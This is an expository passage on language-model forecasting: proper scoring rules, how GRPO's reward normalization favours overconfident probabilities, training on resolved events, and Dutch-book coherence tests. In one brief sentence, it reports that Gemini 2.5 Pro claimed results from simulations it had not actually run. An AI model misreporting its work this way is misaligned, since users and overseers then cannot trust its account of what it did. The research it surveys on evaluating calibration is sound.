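Decision makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one option or another. An example of a conditional question is how likely a recession is if the Democrats win the next election. If the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast, so nobody can score it. Prediction markets refund the bets in that case.

This treatment keeps the rule proper. Let the condition have probability $a$, and let the event have probability $r$ when the condition holds. The expected Brier score of a report $q$, counting zero when the condition fails, is

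$$a\left[(q-r)^2+r(1-r)\right],$$

which is lowest at $q=r$. The cost is in evidence. If each condition has a 5% chance, it takes about 7,000 questions to get 350 scores, and if the condition cannot happen, every report does equally well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones.

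A good score on such questions does not show that the forecaster understands causes. Alexander's example is that voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad whoever wins. Suppose that, well before an election, there is an even chance that the economy will be bad on election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad the following year with probability 90%, and a good one turns bad with probability 10%. The probability of a bad economy the year after a Democratic win is then

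$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74,$$

and after a Republican win it is 0.26. These are the reports that a proper rule rewards, with an expected Brier score of 0.19. But the winner has no effect on the economy in this example. The right answer to the causal question is 50% for either party, and a forecaster who gave it would score 0.25. A voter who took the gap of 48 points for the effect of electing Democrats would be entirely wrong.

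One remedy is to ask for forecasts under more detailed conditions. Given a bad economy on election day, the probability in the example is 90% whichever party wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Alexander suggests that AI could do this for ten variables at once, which would be extremely laborious for people. However, ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, and only one will occur. Researchers could check the forecasts for the other combinations for contradictions, but could not score them without outcomes. The method also fails if the list leaves out a variable that affects both the election and the economy.

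The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure how accurate models' causal forecasts are in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with and without a change to one decision, then compare the difference in outcomes with a model's forecast. Alexander acknowledges that real events are harder to forecast than the game, but thinks the results may still indicate how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

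## Training a forecaster on events that have resolved

Researchers can use past events to train forecasters as well as to test them. The model forecasts an event that happened after its training data ends, and the forecast's score against the actual outcome becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

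The training data were 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, a date was drawn at random between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and the prompt included news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and then stated a probability $q$, and its reward was $-(q-y)^2$. Unlike RLCR, this method needs no separate reward for correctness, because the question fixes the event and the model cannot choose an answer that is sure to be wrong.

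Later runs added about 100,000 questions generated automatically by the company Lightning Rod Labs. The model trained on the questions in chronological order, and only once each because a second pass led it to memorize outcomes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

### Many forecasts, one outcome

An answer to an arithmetic problem can be checked directly, but a single outcome gives little evidence of how likely an event was. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the 90% forecast scores 0.08 higher. If it doesn't, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, so the 70% forecast scores 0.32 higher. On average, the 70% forecast scores $0.3\times0.32-0.7\times0.08=0.04$ higher, even though it receives the lower reward on about seven in ten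 such questions.

Sampling more forecasts of the same event doesn't reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Only adding more events reduces it, and telling 70% from 90% takes about 84 events, as it does when comparing two forecasters. With fewer events, training depends on rare large penalties outweighing frequent small gains.

### How a common training step spoils the rule

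Turtel and colleagues started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The division puts rewards from all questions on a common scale, which tends to stabilize training.

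*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two forecasts, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The forecast with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.08 or 0.32. In the example, the 90% forecast now averages $0.7-0.3=+0.4$ and the honest 70% forecast averages −0.4, so training favours the exaggerated forecast.

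The same happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together. Write each forecast as $q+d_i$, where the deviations $d_i$ are small, average zero and have standard deviation $s$. The slope of the reward $-(q-y)^2$ is $2(y-q)$, so a forecast's reward differs from the group average by about $2(y-q)d_i$. Averaged over the two outcomes, this is

$$2(p-q)\,d_i.$$

Higher forecasts gain when $q$ is below $p$ and lose when it is above, so training settles at $q=p$. But the standard deviation of the rewards is about $2|y-q|s$, and dividing by it leaves $d_i/s$ if the event happens and $-d_i/s$ if it doesn't. The average is now

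$$(2p-1)\,\frac{d_i}{s}.$$

The current forecast $q$ has cancelled out. Training therefore favours higher forecasts at every value of $q$ for an event with a 70% chance, so the forecast rises to 100%, and for an event with a 30% chance it falls to 0%. The factor $2p-1$ is the slope of the expected reward under absolute error, an improper rule that always favours a report of 0 or 1. The division has in effect replaced the Brier score with absolute error. The same happens with the log score, because the division cancels the size of the slope under either score.

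The division does no such harm when every response has a fixed reward, as on a mathematics problem with a known answer. It then changes how much the question counts but not how the responses rank. For an uncertain event, the divisor depends on the outcome and is largest after a surprise, so it shrinks the penalties that make honest forecasts score best on average.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a more general result for large groups. Training with the division pulls forecasts towards a distorted target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. For a yes-or-no event and closely spaced forecasts, the odds of this target are

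$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Training therefore pulls a correct forecast of 70% towards 84%, and once the forecast reaches 84%, towards 93%. The target is still correct at $q=50\%$, so the error grows as the model becomes more confident. With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes.

### Tests of the division

Turtel and colleagues remove the division for much the same reason. They argue that it erases the difference in size between the modest gains when overconfident forecasts come true and the large penalties when they occasionally miss. They offer no proof, but they trained one model with the division and one without, keeping everything else the same. The model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for the other model. In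 one case, the model trained with the division wrote "unless I'm missing something" and then gave a probability of 1. Some events are nearly certain, so an extreme forecast isn't necessarily an error, and these percentages alone don't show how much the division harmed the forecasts.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, ran a cleaner test on events whose true probabilities they knew. They drew 20 probabilities at random between 0 and 1, generated outcomes from them, and trained a minimal model to choose a forecast between 1% and 99% under the log score. With the division, the model forecast 1% for every probability below one half and 99% for every one above. Its calibration error was 0.239, almost exactly what such a policy should produce, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether suppressing a gene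 would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, but accuracy was 67% and 68% respectively, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues found that, on real events, the division made forecasts progressively worse during training under both the Brier and log scores. Accuracy hardly changed, and most of the damage was to calibration, as the derivation predicts.

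When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, their model sometimes switched into Chinese mid-sentence or produced gibberish, so they added penalties for both and for missing explanations. These penalties don't depend on the stated probability or the outcome, so they don't change which probability is best to report.

### Accuracy and simulated trading

The table gives results on the test questions. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing. Both trained models learned from the generated questions as well as the real ones.

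| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly helped. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on a test of this size, and the trained models were close to that level. The evidence that they outperform o1, a leading reasoning model when the work began, is weaker. The advantage was statistically significant for ReMax but not for GRPO, and the researchers don't report a result for seven o1 forecasts combined. ReMax had scored 0.199 when trained on the 10,000 real questions alone. Its score improved after the researchers added questions and combined forecasts, but they made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

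The market was much more accurate than any model, but Turtel and colleagues simulated whether the models could still make money trading on it. In the simulation, a model buys one "yes" share if its probability is above the market price and one "no" share if it is below, paying an extra cent for costs. A winning share pays a dollar. Over all 1,265 questions, ReMax made $52 on $433 spent, GRPO without the division made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39.

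A forecaster less accurate than the market can still profit, because the trade depends only on whether its forecast is above or below the price. Suppose the market price implies 50%, the true probability is 60% and the model forecasts 90%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, yet buying a $1 contract at 51 cents earns 9 cents on average. The trading test therefore shows that the forecasts contained information missing from the prices, but not that the stated probabilities were right.

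If the prices had been the true probabilities and the questions independent, each model would have lost about $13 in costs, with a standard deviation of about $14. A profit of $52 is hard to attribute to luck, although correlated questions would widen the range of profits that chance could produce, and any leaked outcomes would raise the profit. The $13 difference in profit between ReMax and o1 could easily be chance. ReMax's profit came almost entirely from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. It had no detectable advantage on questions where the market was confident. The simulation assumes that a trader could buy at the last quoted price plus a cent, which may not hold in thinly traded markets.

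### Market prices in place of outcomes

One way to avoid noisy outcomes is to train on market prices. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and rewarded small Qwen models with

$$m\ln q+(1-m)\ln(1-q),$$

where $m$ is the current price. This is the expected log score if the price is the true probability. By the end of training, the models averaged between −0.31 and −0.42, compared with −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this measures how well they predicted prices, which Claude had not trained to do. A model that reproduced the market's mistakes would get the best possible score.

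Levy argued that outcomes are too noisy for efficient training, partly because of an experiment with school mathematics. He kept problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and drew a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. A model trained on these outcomes got about 65% of the answers right, compared with 75% when trained on the answers themselves and 67.5% when rewarded only for the format of its reply.

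The division is a likely cause. It would push a correct answer of 60 towards 100, which counts as wrong, whereas noise alone wouldn't be expected to push answers in that direction. In an October 2026 note, Levy says he used the division without knowing its effect and that this weakens his results on outcomes. In another of his failures, models trained on resolved questions ended up answering 50% every time. The division doesn't obviously explain that failure, because it should favour extremes, but noise may.

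Training on outcomes can work at a larger scale. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions with a Brier reward and no division. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a rescaled log score where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened from 65% to 69%. The trained model scored marginally higher than the best general models tested. Training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded.

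### Questions written from the news

Even bad reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another filtered and edited them down to 52,183. Over 40% of the questions selected for editing contained their own answer, and leaving such leaks in the training data made the forecasts worse.

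The model, Qwen3-8B, gives an answer and a probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues first tried the RLCR reward, which gives little incentive to guess when no answer is likely to be right, as with many questions about the future. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence. They then added another point for a right answer, which cut the share of "Unknown" to about 4%. For an answer with an accurately stated probability $p$ of being right, this raised the expected reward from $p^2$ to $p+p^2$, or from 0.01 to 0.11 when $p$ is 10%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the expected reward is still highest when the model reports its actual confidence. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score on the validation questions was equally good.

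They also left out the division, but their reason was that it destabilizes training when rewards vary little within a group. This fits the derivation too, because the division pushes forecasts of 69% and 71% as strongly as forecasts of 10% and 90%.

On 302 later questions from news outlets not in the training set, the finished model, OpenForecaster 8B, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which had no forecasting training. It was also more accurate than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but less accurate than some other large models.

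*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the models in the studies by Turtel and colleagues and by Mantic learn to forecast from material collected for them, but not to search for it. *AlphaBet* also trains its model to search a dated news archive, and scores the model's forecasts of each event at several dates. The model's Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. To find the source of the gain, Ye, Zhang and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. The articles it had found improved the scores of four readers by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

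### A reporting policy and a belief

Success in these experiments shows that a model has a good reporting policy for the kinds of question and evidence it trained on, meaning that it gives probabilities that fit the outcomes better than before. The policy might draw on a belief about each event, or on learned frequencies for types of question and evidence, and the Brier score rewards both equally. Mantic's model did use more than the overall base rate, since giving the previous tournament's frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored only 22.3.

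Some of the improvement seems to come from a general change in how the model reports probabilities. In *AlphaBet*, the trained model was still 0.035 better than the untrained one when both saw only the question. This change can also depend on the question format. Chandak and colleagues found that training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set. The format should have mattered less if training had simply taught the model to report what it believed about the future. Calibration did improve on tests of factual knowledge and science, but lowering an overconfident model's confidence on every question could have the same effect.

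Another test is whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues report that training reduced contradictions among forecasts of events up to 2028 by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. *OpenForecaster*, a web post about the same model, gives smaller reductions of 15% and 4%. Its breakdown by type of contradiction shows that forecasts for an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%, became more contradictory after training, by 46% and 37%. The reward scored each forecast separately, so it never directly penalized contradictions between them.

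## Stock-return forecasts tested for contradictions

The probabilities forecast for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, and anyone can check whether they do before the outcome is known. Probabilities are coherent if they obey this and all the other laws of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured how far language models' forecasts of stock returns are from coherent.

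### De Finetti's theorem

A stated probability can be treated as a price. If a model gives an event a probability of 60%, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.60, and a bettor may buy it from the model or sell it to the model. If the model gives 60% to a stock rising and 50% to the same stock not rising, the bettor can sell it one ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.10. Only one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays 1 and makes a sure profit of 0.10. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

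A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no combination of bets priced at those probabilities that makes money in every outcome. If the probabilities are coherent, every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero under the shared distribution. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so there can't be one.

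Conversely, any contradiction, however indirect, gives a bettor a sure profit. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews explains that having both directions is useful in practice because a set of answers that passes the test contains no contradictions, whereas separate checks might miss some.

### The sure profit and the nearest coherent forecast

Divide the possible outcomes into the finest cases that the events distinguish. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in case $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$. The bettor stakes $b_i$ on each event, where a negative stake is a bet against it. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1:

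$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are linear, and computers solve such problems quickly.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same answer. To find it here, imagine an opponent who sees the bets and then picks a probability distribution $\pi$ over the cases to make the bettor's expected profit as small as possible. The opponent can do no better than to put everything on the bettor's worst case, so the guaranteed profit is unchanged. By the minimax theorem, it is also unchanged if the opponent has to pick first. The bettor then knows $\pi$ and stakes everything on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under $\pi$. So

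$$\ell(p)=\min_\pi\;\max_i\;\Bigl|\,p_i-\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j\Bigr|.$$

The right-hand side is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any single probability. It is zero only if the stated probabilities are coherent, which proves the converse half of the theorem.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with an especially incoherent set of answers. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall within one standard deviation below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall within one standard deviation above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either range. The two parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. The payouts cancel if the return lands in either part, and no ticket pays out if it lands elsewhere, so the bettor keeps about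 0.011 in every case. The nearest coherent forecast raises each part and lowers the whole by 0.011, giving 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806.

### A report that scores better whatever happens

An incoherent set of reports also has a worse Brier score than necessary. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. One of the two happens, so the squared errors add up to $0.16+0.36=0.52$ either way. Two reports of 50% would give $0.25+0.25=0.50$, which is better regardless of the outcome.

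The same holds for any incoherent set. Picture each set of reports as a point in space. The coherent sets form a convex region whose corners are the possible outcomes. Take the incoherent point $q$, the coherent point $r$ nearest to it in ordinary distance, and any outcome $w$. The angle at $r$ between $q$ and $w$ is never less than a right angle, because otherwise a small step from $r$ towards $w$ would lead to a coherent point closer to $q$. By Pythagoras,

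$$\|r-w\|^2\le\|q-w\|^2-\|q-r\|^2.$$

The squared distance to $w$ is the total squared error if $w$ happens, so the repair always lowers that error by at least the squared size of the repair. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this argument to extend an older theorem to partial repairs, which remove only some kinds of contradiction.

Whatever a forecaster believes, they would therefore expect the repaired set to get a better Brier score than the incoherent one, so the incoherent set is never the best one to report. This means we can't interpret an incoherent set as the honest report of one coherent belief by appealing to the proof that honest reports get the best expected score under a proper rule.

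The guarantee covers only the total score, so the repair can make an individual report's score worse. If the event in the example happens, the score for the event worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, while the score for the negation improves from 0.36 to 0.25.

### The experiment with fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar sampled 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date, between August and December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns in units of their standard deviation and did not name the company. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, to mimic different users asking different questions. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models.

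GPT-OSS-120B, the model studied most closely, had a mean sure profit of 0.002 per unit staked, so on average its forecasts could be made coherent by changing each probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The profit reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. The prompt specified four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of no more than 0.00005. Random variation between sessions also explains little of the profit, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

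At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.199. A model that answered "50%" to every question would have a profit of 0.25, since four mutually exclusive ranges can't all have a probability of one half.

Accuracy varied far less, with mean Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while the sure profits differed by a factor of almost 100. One reason is that daily returns are very hard to predict. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero with the stated standard deviation, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. Another reason is that the Brier score squares the size of a contradiction, while the betting profit is proportional to it. Given Mistral's profit of 0.199, repairing its contradictions would have improved its average Brier score by at least $0.199^2/14$, or 0.003. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement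 is less than a millionth.

The models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence can't substitute for accuracy, though, because a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, since their training data extends past the test dates. A model that had memorized every outcome would be both coherent and accurate without any skill at forecasting. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period, so it could not have seen the returns in training.

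The measure also works for forecasts whose outcomes won't be known for years. For returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its mean profit for next-day returns.

### Linked questions and irrelevant notes

Adding questions can't lower the sure profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and then added 16 questions about both at once, the profit rose by 0.0024. To separate the effect of links between questions from the effect of the number of questions, they compared sets of eight questions. In the linked sets, four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events, and in the others the joint events were spread out. The linked sets had a higher profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. They would have a higher profit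 even if every answer contained the same small error, because an exact sum reveals errors that looser relations don't, so the result doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events.

Changes to the prompt had larger effects. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a recent headline about it raised the profit much more. Every session about that stock-day included the same headline, so a coherent forecaster might have changed all its probabilities but would not have contradicted itself. Giving the model a count of past returns in each range lowered the profit, but telling it to count them itself raised the profit, perhaps because it counted or adjusted differently from one session to the next.

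Irrelevant notes from the person asking could raise the profit tenfold. The notes with the largest effects were an uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism, but mentioning a morning coffee also raised it significantly. A stated number could have this effect by pulling both answers towards it. Suppose the model would otherwise give 16% to an event and 84% to its complement, and the note moves each answer a quarter of the way towards 70%. The answers become 29.5% and 80.5%, which add up to 110%. Coherence is only required of probabilities that rest on the same information, and the sessions with a gut feeling contained slightly different information, because a gut feeling is weak evidence and it concerned a different event in each session. The contradictions after the mention of coffee can't be explained this way, because the coffee is not evidence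 about either event.

### Why separate sessions need not share one probability function

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the sure profit available from GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and other world events. Across separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, the share was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but lack a common representation that persists between chats.

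If the answers from separate sessions allow a Dutch book, then by de Finetti's theorem no single probability function gives them all. A model can produce such answers and still behave regularly. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so its answers were close to a fixed function of the text. Such a function can assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.82 to three questions even when the first two should sum to the third.

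Pre-training does little to discourage this. Dragonevskiy considers a body of text by two authors with different writing styles, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If the style of a passage identifies its author 70% of the time, a model that predicts the text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 70% in the style of the author who asserts it and 30% in the other style. A bettor can then buy the claim at 0.30 and sell it at 0.70. The training loss doesn't penalize this inconsistency because it never compares the two contexts. This could explain why a change of tone alters an answer, but not the contradictions in the basic stock experiment, where only the event changed between prompts.

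Andrews recommends testing coherence within a fixed role, since it isn't clear that a model's answers when playing a cautious accountant should agree with its answers when playing a gambler. In every session, he and Sarkar used the same instruction to act as a probabilistic forecaster.

Coherence within one prompt is also weaker evidence of a belief than it looks. A model that sees all 14 events together can choose four numbers for the four ranges and add them up to get the other probabilities. Its answers will then be coherent even if the four numbers don't reflect any prior belief. Getting the same four numbers from a differently worded prompt would be better evidence.

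### Checks on other kinds of question

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten specific rules on real forecasting questions. One is that the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ must equal the probability of both. They also measure contradictions by a bettor's sure profit, but in a market whose payoffs follow the log score. For a probability $p$ for an event and $n$ for its negation, the profit is

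$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)}+\sqrt{(1-p)n}\right).$$

Reports of 50% and 60% give 0.010, and reports of 89% and 1% give 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs, because each sum differs from 100% by ten percentage points. As with the two scoring rules, the choice between the measures depends on how much errors near certainty matter.

On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contradicted itself at least as badly as the 50% and 60% pair in 58% of the negation tests and 56% of the paraphrase tests. Newer models may do much better on simple pairs. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up almost perfectly.

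Some checks predicted accuracy better than others. Across the forecasters tested, violations of the conditional-probability rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can pass the negation test by always writing "50%", so it isn't surprising that the test is a poor predictor of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at forecasting both accurately and consistently.

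They then tried to use repairs to improve forecasts. Their program took a question, generated logically related ones, repaired GPT-4o-mini's answers to the whole group and returned the repaired answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the repair, but neither their consistency under other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. The mathematical guarantee does not cover the accuracy of that single answer, because it applies only to the total score on the group.

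The direction of the contradictions may give some indication of their cause. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. The probabilities of $A$ and of "$B$ but not $A$" should add up to the probability of "$A$ or $B$", but on average the parts came to more than the whole, as they do in people's judgments. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that there is a coherent probability $\theta$ underneath, and that the forecaster draws $N$ samples from it and combines them with a prior centred on 50%. The average report is then

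$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the prior. With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, underlying probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50% become reports of 34%, 26% and 50%, and the parts exceed the whole by ten points. An event and its negation would still add up to 100%, so the simplest check would miss the distortion altogether.

In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the probabilities of the parts add up to less than the probability of the whole, so a pull towards 50% can't explain the incoherence. This is only one set of answers, but it suggests that not all incoherence has the same source.

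### Updating on new evidence

Coherence also constrains how probabilities should change with new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster should multiply the prior odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Filbry and colleagues tested language models with invented protein classes. The prompt gave the prior probability of each of eight classes, the statistical properties of each class and the results of experiments, so the correct answer could be computed. Without extended reasoning, five open models soon departed from that answer. By the end, they gave the true class a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came close to the correct answer. In a harder version that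 required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run, but it closely matched the correct answer once it could execute code.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, among models with only pre-training, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests models without new evidence by having a model answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Those answers add no information about the world, so the model's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, but the paper finds that they do in the early rounds.

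Following Bayes' rule doesn't always help. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic, and the heuristic updates often gave better task results. They infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. A positive result should raise the probability to 33%. If a model assumed that only 5% of the healthy test positive, applying Bayes' rule exactly would give 67%. If it instead used a rough heuristic that limits how far it updates, it might reach 40%, which is inconsistent with its own assumptions but much closer to the correct answer.

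### Whether models ought to be coherent

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether contradictory beliefs are a fault in a language model, as they are in a person, or whether a model is more like a toaster, which is neither rational nor irrational.

Their answer depends on training. Being false is a defect in a belief but not in something imagined. If a model has only been pre-trained, its internal states serve to predict text, and how well they do so doesn't depend on whether they are true. Text is full of disagreement, so requiring coherence would work against the model's purpose. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give the same states the new function of representing the world correctly. Incoherence then becomes a defect, because the world contains no contradictions.

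Hofweber and colleagues recognize that the link to truth is the weak point in their argument, since human raters reward what they believe to be true. On their account, there would seem to be a stronger case for holding forecasting models trained on resolved events to a standard of coherence, because their reward came from the outcomes themselves. A Brier reward favours coherent reports as long as they rest on the same information, but OpenForecaster's growing contradictions between events and their negations showed that training doesn't always produce coherence.

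Hofweber and colleagues also propose a definition of a model's degree of belief in a claim. It is the total probability of all affirmative replies when the model is asked whether the claim is true, divided by the total probability of affirmative and negative replies. Li and colleagues measured almost exactly this in Qwen3.8-27B, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. In 196 of 480 pairs, both a statement and its negation were below 50%. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 29 points, compared with 12 points when the model wrote its probabilities out. If the definition is right, the model's beliefs are badly incoherent. It seems at least as likely that the first token reflects a preference for "no" that has little to do with belief.

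Users have a reason to want coherent forecasts however that debate turns out. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation, someone who acts on any probability above 55% could act on either one, depending on how they phrased the question.

### Repaired reports and beliefs

If there was a coherent belief behind the reports to begin with, a repair brings them closer to it in total squared distance, because the geometric argument holds for every point in the coherent region and not only for the corners. In the example based on Zhu and Griffiths' model, a repair turns the reports of 34%, 26% and 50% into about 31%, 23% and 53%. The underlying probabilities were 30%, 20% and 50%, so the first two reports move closer and the third moves away. Undoing the pull towards 50% would have recovered all three exactly, but that requires knowing how the errors arose. Treating belief as a noisy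 hidden variable is meant to answer questions of that kind.

The repair produces a coherent set with a better Brier score even if there was no such belief, so neither the coherence nor the better score is evidence of belief. The repaired numbers also depend on the distance measure, so a repair based on the log score can give different numbers from one based on squared error.

Training for coherence has the same limitation, because a model can become coherent without knowing much. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that searched for Dutch books. Contradictions between statements and their negations fell a hundredfold, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training prevented the uninformative answers. A seven-billion-parameter model had very low incoherence but was almost totally confident on most questions.

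Incoherence doesn't rule out belief either. People often hold inconsistent beliefs, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests coherence using the law of iterated expectation, notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. We would have more reason to treat the repaired numbers as the model's beliefs if they were better than the original reports at predicting something not used in the repair, such as the model's answers to new questions or the bets it accepts.

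## Medical diagnoses compared with stated probabilities

Coherence tests compare a model's stated probabilities with each other. Researchers can also compare them with the model's decisions, but a single decision reveals little about the model's actual probability, because it also depends on the model's threshold for acting. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease and recommends against treatment. This is consistent with the stated 30% if the model recommends treatment only above 40%. But the model would make the same recommendation if its actual probability were 60% and its threshold were 70%. It might have a threshold that high if it counted needless treatment as much worse than a missed disease.

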